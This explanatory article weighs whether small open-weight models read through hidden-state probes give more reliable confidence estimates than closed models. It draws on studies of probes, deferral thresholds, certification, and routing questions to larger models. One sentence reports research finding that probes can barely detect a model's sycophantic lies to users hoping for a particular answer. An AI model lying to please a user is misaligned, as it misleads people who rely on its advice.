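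Results for one kind of question may not hold for another, even with the same model. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) cites tests on 37 datasets in which Jev's probabilities for multiple-choice options were calibrated. Jev's yes-or-no probabilities ranked answers well, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for them.

A model can also score well on average while changing its answers when the wording changes. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, now includes 120 questions in its index of decision models that it repeats with the options reordered, the labels swapped or the question negated. Its main score now also rewards calibrated confidence. Right answers score between 50 and 100 and wrong ones between 0 and 50, and higher confidence raises the score for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one. The exact formula determines whether this encourages honest probabilities.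 If the score changed linearly with confidence, a model that was right 70% of the time would average 64 by reporting 70% confidence and 70 by reporting 100%.

Requests for advice can have several right answers at once, a problem that most calibration tests leave out. Suppose someone asks what might ease a stiff back, and the options are walking, stretching, a warm bath and a week in bed. The probabilities for a single choice must add up to one, so if the first three are equally good, each can get at most about 0.33. Reading that figure as the chance that walking helps would badly understate it. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* tested OpenAI's model, Jev and Liquid AI's d1 on questions with more than one right answer, and found that models can favour one right option over another. In one version of a test with passages about two players, Jev and d1 favoured the older player's passage and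 OpenAI's model favoured the younger player's. All of these services allow a separate yes-or-no question about each option, which keeps the options from competing for probability.

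## Whether open weights make a smaller model the better-calibrated adviser

Suppose someone can get advice from a small open-weight model on their own computer, with a probe reading its hidden states, or from a stronger closed model that returns only text. The case for choosing the small model because its confidence is more reliable has five premises:

1. Small models carry a usable internal signal of their own errors.
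2. The signal holds up on the questions people ask.
3. It is better than any confidence estimate available for the closed model.
4. Better confidence makes up for the small model's extra mistakes.
5. People act sensibly on the confidence they see.

Software that withholds doubtful answers depends less on the last premise, because nobody has to interpret a number.

### Error signals in small models

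Confidence scores from even very small models contain some information about their errors. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters that got 49.6% of its test questions right. Keeping only the more confident half of its answers raised accuracy to between 62% and 66%, depending on the score, and to 67% with three scores combined. Recalibration cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.181 to between 0.014 and 0.032. The study also compared copies of a model stored at different numerical precision, which requires the weights, and treated disagreement between them as a warning. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this ranked answers worse than plain entropy did.

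Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, is more pessimistic about token probabilities. Mudgal tested models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer, and in 32 of 35 model-dataset combinations the average token entropy was almost zero whether the answer was right or wrong. But in one example, a Qwen model answered "D" with zero entropy, then gave D, A, B, D and C when sampled five times. A model that put all its probability on "D" would have answered "D" every time, so the near-zero entropies may come partly from how Mudgal measured them. The tests also had only 20 to 50 questions each. Sampling exposed uncertainty in some of the models but not in Gemma 3 1B, which repeated its wrong answers.

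The best evidence comes from probes. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of detecting wrong answers on 17 datasets. The best probe for each model had an average AUROC of 0.75 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.78 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.76 for both Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. A model apparently doesn't need to be large to have a useful error signal.

In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) strengthened the signal by fine-tuning Qwen 3.5 models so that their hidden states predicted whether their answers were right. They then withheld the answers that a probe rated lowest. In five of six comparisons, this left fewer wrong answers than withholding the same number by sequence probability, by the gap between the top two options' logits, or by a confidence token the model had learned to write. The first premise therefore looks sound for someone with labelled questions to train on.

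### From benchmarks to people's questions

Li, Fang and colleagues trained each probe on 60% of a dataset and tested it on another 20%. Testing on the same dataset favours the probe, but the results still varied widely by task. On Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier that Azaria and Mitchell introduced had an AUROC of 0.93 for calls to software tools, 0.81 for question answering and 0.67 for summaries. On Llama 3.2 3B, its AUROC for summaries was 0.57. People often ask for advice about a long document, such as a lease, and summarising is probably closer to that task than answering trivia questions is.

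There may also be too little labelled data. In a separate efficiency test, Li, Fang and colleagues used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets. The same classifier averaged 0.58 on Llama 3.2 3B, while a method that compares sampled answers reached 0.79. These figures are very noisy, with about 20 test examples per dataset, but they are a reason not to expect a good probe from a few dozen labelled questions.

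How well a model's uncertainty matches its accuracy on real-world estimates also depends on the subject. *OpenEstimate* (2025) asked language models to estimate real quantities and express their uncertainty. That uncertainty predicted accuracy well on data from NHANES, a US health survey, but not necessarily on company data from PitchBook or job data from Glassdoor. Ying and colleagues also found that probes can barely detect sycophantic lies, which is a problem for an adviser because requests for advice often reveal what the user hopes to hear.

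All of these tests use questions chosen because someone already knew the answers. Anyone deploying a small model could label a few hundred typical requests and test a probe on them, but until they do, the second premise is largely an assumption.

### More access to the same model

Li, Fang and colleagues tested whether hidden states improve on text for the same model, not whether a small open model beats a large closed one. The table gives the best average AUROC that any method reached at each level of access.

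| Model | Text only | Token probabilities | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Methods that use hidden states gave the best result on every model, by four to six points over the best alternative, but the typical gain was much smaller. For Llama 3.2 3B, the average score was 0.66 whether the methods used text, token probabilities or hidden states. The best-scoring probes were also trained on labelled answers, while the text and token-probability methods had no training. Contrast-consistent search, which uses hidden states but almost no labels, averaged between 0.57 and 0.60. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from combining hidden states with labels.

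Probes are also much faster. On Llama 3.2 3B, scoring up to 100 examples took about 5 seconds with perplexity or the Azaria–Mitchell classifier, but more than 430 seconds with most methods that needed the model to generate five extra answers. For someone using a model to answer thousands of questions a day, speed may matter more than a few points of AUROC.

Token probabilities alone add less. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) tested them on Gemini 1.0 Pro, an old closed model, against comparisons of 15 sampled answers and against language models acting as judges. The table gives the best F1 score in each group of methods. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the method accepts.

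| Dataset | Sampled text | Token probabilities | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| PopQA (trivia) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The best method using sampled text outperformed the best using token probabilities on all six datasets, mostly by small margins. Bouchard and Chauhan gave sampled text a slight advantage by choosing from six text methods but only two token-probability methods. Even so, the results suggest that users of a closed model lose little by not seeing token probabilities if they can draw extra samples. The judges in the study were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, so newer ones might do better.

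Text-only methods that use less compute can also work when the possible answers are known in advance. Wang and Zhang found that asking a model to spread its probability over the candidate answers gave the best calibration on such questions. Asking for its top few candidates was slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

### A small open model against a large closed one

A direct test would give a small open model and a current closed one the same requests for advice, use the best available confidence method for each, and count the mistakes that reach the reader. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this test, but its models were given a screenshot and an instruction and had to choose where to click, not give advice.

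When the models stated their confidence, the closed ones did better. The average AUROC was 0.54 for open models specialised in clicking, 0.60 for general open models, and 0.68 for the closed models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the closed models' greater ability explains part of the difference.

The comparison between open and closed models changes when methods can use the open models' hidden states. The next table shows results averaged over four datasets, using the best hidden-state method on each dataset for the open models and the best text-only method for the closed ones.

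| Model | Access | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Hidden states | 41% | 0.83 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | Hidden states | 50% | 0.83 |
| POINTS-GUI-G 8B | Hidden states | 68% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | Text only | 60% | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Text only | 38% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text only | 38% | 0.87 |

The small models with probes were better than two of the three closed models at ranking their own clicks by likelihood of being right, but worse than Gemini. On one dataset, Gemini's stated confidence split its clicks into two groups, one 95% right and the other 2% right. A closed model's stated confidence can therefore be a very good guide to its errors without anyone reading its hidden states.

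These results don't show what would happen with a weaker open adviser and a stronger closed one, because the 8-billion-parameter POINTS model specialises in clicking and was more accurate than any of the closed models. The closed models also had to answer in one attempt without tools, while the open models' probes had been trained on labelled clicks from the same datasets.

Results from open models also predicted poorly which method would work on a closed one. Kumar and colleagues ranked eight methods on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and on each closed model, and the average rank correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. A user of a closed model should test several methods on it.

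Results for Llama models allow an indirect comparison on questions closer to advice. Li, Fang and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on seven of their datasets, and the best text-only method, the model's stated confidence, had an average AUROC of 0.71. On the same datasets, the Azaria–Mitchell classifier averaged 0.77 on the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 0.81 on the 8-billion one. If the 70B model were available only as text, the classifier would rank the smaller models' answers better than stated confidence would rank the 70B model's.

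But AUROC measures how well a confidence score ranks a model's right answers above its own wrong ones. If the large model makes far fewer mistakes, its reader may still see fewer of them even when its AUROC is lower. The third premise is plausible for some pairs of models and false for others, and it is not enough to decide between the two models in a pair.

### What better confidence can and can't make up for

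Consider an invented closed model that is right 90% of the time and always says it is 99% sure. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is

0.9 × (1 − 0.99)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.99)² = 0.098

A small model that is right 65% of the time and assigns 65% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.228. It makes three and a half times as many mistakes as a model that is right 90% of the time, and its confidence doesn't help a user identify them.

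Suppose a probe can divide the small model's answers into two equal groups, one 95% right and the other 35% right. If the model reports those two rates as its confidence, its Brier score falls to 0.138. That is still worse than the closed model's score, because the probe hasn't corrected any answers. The small model gains an advantage only if it declines to answer the doubtful half. The table shows the results for 100 questions. It also includes a version of the closed model that withholds its 20 least certain answers, assuming the remaining 80 are 96% right.

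| Adviser | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Small model | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| Small model, deferring on half | 50 | 2.5 | 5% |
| Closed model, deferring on 20 | 80 | 3.2 | 4% |

When it can defer, the small model's answers are safer than those of the closed model, which answers everything. But the user gets half as many answers, and 17.5 of the 50 withheld answers were right.

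Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of an unanswered question. Alkiek and colleagues choose their thresholds by minimising

R = E[wrong answers] + λ E[seconds of delay] + μ E[deferrals]

A wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, each second of delay as λ, and a deferral as μ. Ignoring delay, the loss per question is 0.10 for the closed model that answers everything and 0.025 + 0.5μ for the small model that defers. The small model is better only if the loss from a deferral is less than 15% of the loss from a wrong answer. That could be true for a question about a drug dose when a pharmacist is available, but probably not for someone with nobody else to ask. If the closed model also defers, the limit falls to about 2%. So the closed model would regain most of its advantage if it could rank its answers even modestly well, perhaps by using repeated samples.

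The probe in this example is also good, with an AUROC of 0.83. The 0.6-billion-parameter model in *One Model, Two Precisions* was much less safe. Even when it answered only the more confident half of its questions, a third of its answers were wrong.

Better confidence can also raise accuracy by showing a model where more effort would help. Alkiek and colleagues let Qwen 3.5 4B answer either directly or after a chain of reasoning. The software takes these steps:

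1. One probe reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt. If a direct answer seems likely to fail, the model skips it and reasons first.
2. Otherwise the model answers directly, and another probe reads the hidden state at the end of the answer.
3. If the answer looks wrong, the model starts again with reasoning.
4. If the final answer still looks wrong, the software can pass the question to a person.

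With deferral switched off, the method scored 85.7% on MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, in an average of 33 seconds. Always answering directly scored 78.8% in 10 seconds, and always reasoning scored 86.2% in 81 seconds. Compared with always reasoning, hidden-state access saved more than half the time and lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points.

### Limits found in eleven open models

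A deployer may want a guarantee that the answers left after deferral contain no more than a chosen share of errors. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tried to provide this guarantee for eleven post-trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

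Shen set aside 200 questions from each test for calibration. For every possible threshold, the method counts the errors among the answers above it and calculates the highest true error rate compatible with that count at 95% confidence. Trying many thresholds makes a lucky result more likely, so the method divides the permitted 5% chance of a false guarantee among them. With m thresholds and no errors in n answers, the bound is

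highest error rate = 1 − (0.05 / m)^(1/n)

With 20 thresholds and 50 answers, all of them right, this gives an upper bound of 11.3% on the error rate, which is too high to certify a rate below 10%.

At a limit of 20% errors, Shen could certify only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and test:

| Model and test | Share answered | Errors among those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
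| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No model passed at 10%. The small calibration sets explain some of the failures. For example, Gemma 3 12B received no certificate even though it answered 89.2% of the ARC-Challenge test questions correctly, slightly more than Qwen2.5 7B. For most of the other models, confidence scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones well. AUROC never exceeded 0.66 and was often close to 0.5, so raising the threshold removed few errors.

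Recalibration reduced the calibration error but did not improve deferral, because it left the answers in the same order of confidence. Gemma 3 1B was right on about a quarter of the ARC-Challenge questions but usually stated high confidence, with an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 0.262, because dividing a positive logit by any temperature leaves the confidence above 50%. If every stated confidence is above 50% and accuracy is about 25%, the ECE must stay above about 0.25. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the logit, reduced it to 0.030.

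Thresholds didn't carry over from one test to the other either. When Shen took thresholds that kept errors below 20% on ARC-Challenge and used them on TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. A threshold set on general questions could fail in the same way on questions about tax. The certificate wouldn't reveal the problem, because it assumes that future questions resemble the calibration questions.

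Shen tested only stated confidence, which a closed model can also provide, so the low AUROCs are not evidence against probes. The same certification method could use a probe's score, but certifying a 10% error rate from 200 questions would still be difficult, and new subjects would still need new certificates.

Models can also learn to decline to answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained versions of a model with different penalties for wrong answers. It passed each maths problem from the most cautious version to the least cautious until one answered. Stopping before the least cautious version gave 88.5% right answers, 6.9% wrong answers and 4.6% "I don't know". Adding that version raised right answers by 1.4 percentage points and wrong answers by 3.1, so nearly seven in ten of the answers it added were wrong.

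### What people do with the confidence they see

A well-calibrated confidence estimate is useful only if it changes someone's decision. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured two ways this information can get lost. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. If the model is 70% confident and readers are 85% confident, the gap is 15 percentage points. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones.

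People generally overestimate the accuracy of language models, according to UC Irvine's (2025) summary of the study, which was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In the summary, Steyvers says that models could learn to give explanations that let users judge uncertainty. A probe's estimate therefore helps little if the answer beside it sounds certain.

Showing uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people better at spotting errors. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants answered questions with a language model's help and then rated their confidence in their final answers from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.25 with no uncertainty display, 4.09 with one score for the whole answer, and 3.96 with scores for individual relations within it. Scores for individual tokens made no significant difference.

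Participants were more confident when the model was right, but the displays didn't widen that difference significantly. The displays seem to have made people more doubtful in general, rather than more doubtful of wrong answers in particular. That may still help someone who trusts models too much. These ratings measure how sure people felt, not whether their decisions improved.

People may make better decisions when the confidence they are shown differs from the calibrated value. Prospect theory holds that people distort probabilities when making decisions. In one standard version, they treat a 90% chance as if it were about 71%. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) adjusted a calibrated model's confidence to allow for such distortions and reports that people's decisions improved. If this holds for advice, a developer would have to choose between showing the calibrated number and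 showing one that leads to better decisions. A reader who later learned about the adjustment might reasonably trust the numbers less.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether models act on the confidence they state, for example by declining to answer when a mistake would have serious consequences. Researchers seldom test this. A deferral rule in the software avoids the problem, and the reader doesn't have to interpret a percentage. The reader still has to respond sensibly when no answer is available.

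### Privacy, cost and passing questions on

A small local model can be the right choice even if its confidence is no better calibrated than a closed model's. Alkiek and colleagues list advantages such as working offline and keeping data on the premises, which matter for medical records and lawyers' files. A contract with a provider can also cover sensitive data, but smaller organisations may lack the legal and technical staff to arrange one. Their only realistic alternative to a small model may be no model, so its confidence estimates only need to be good enough to make it safe to use.

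Cost also favours small models. Alkiek and colleagues put the price of a frontier model at $50 per million output tokens in September 2026, so a 2,000-token answer costs 10 cents. A local model has no price per token, but its owner pays for hardware, electricity and labelling questions for the probe.

When privacy isn't a barrier, a small model can answer the easy questions and pass the rest to a larger one. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the closed model is right on 98% of the small model's confident half and 82% of its doubtful half, or 90% overall. If the small model answers the first half and passes on the second, every question gets an answer. Out of 100 answers, the small model gets 2.5 wrong and the closed model gets 9 wrong, for a total of 11.5. The closed model alone would get 10 wrong, but would need twice as many calls.

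Results from real systems are similar. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) used pairs of small and large models to score educational assessments. Sending only the small model's less certain decisions to the large model cut costs by 76% for the Claude pair, 49% for the GPT pair and 81% for the Gemini pair, compared with always using the large model. The Gemini pair's agreement with the correct scores was also measurably lower, because the small model's confidence was uninformative. All three companies' models are closed, so such savings don't require open weights.

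Open weights do let software decide whether to use the small model before it writes anything. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a cheap model would succeed and called a more expensive one when it seemed likely to fail. On a set of maths problems, this matched the 91.2% accuracy of gpt-oss-20b at its medium reasoning setting for 17% less money. In *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026), a local model suggests code, and the software calls a cloud model if the average probability of the first few tokens is too low or if the programmer ignores the suggestion and keeps typing. Advice rarely gets such quick feedback. For example, someone who is told the wrong dose may not discover the mistake in time.

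Calibration can matter more for routing than for deferral. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) divided questions between an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by comparing the two models' confidence. Calibrated confidence gave better results than raw confidence on every dataset. If the small model is 95% confident but right 70% of the time, and the large model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, comparing raw confidence would send the question to the wrong model.

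A stronger fallback model can also matter more than the signal that decides when to use it. Mudgal had a 360-million-parameter model hand over questions when its sampled answers disagreed. Average accuracy rose by 3 percentage points when a larger model from the same family answered them and by 26 when the stronger Phi-3.5-mini did. These are small tests, and on one dataset the small model handed over 80% of the questions, so much of the gain came from using the better model.
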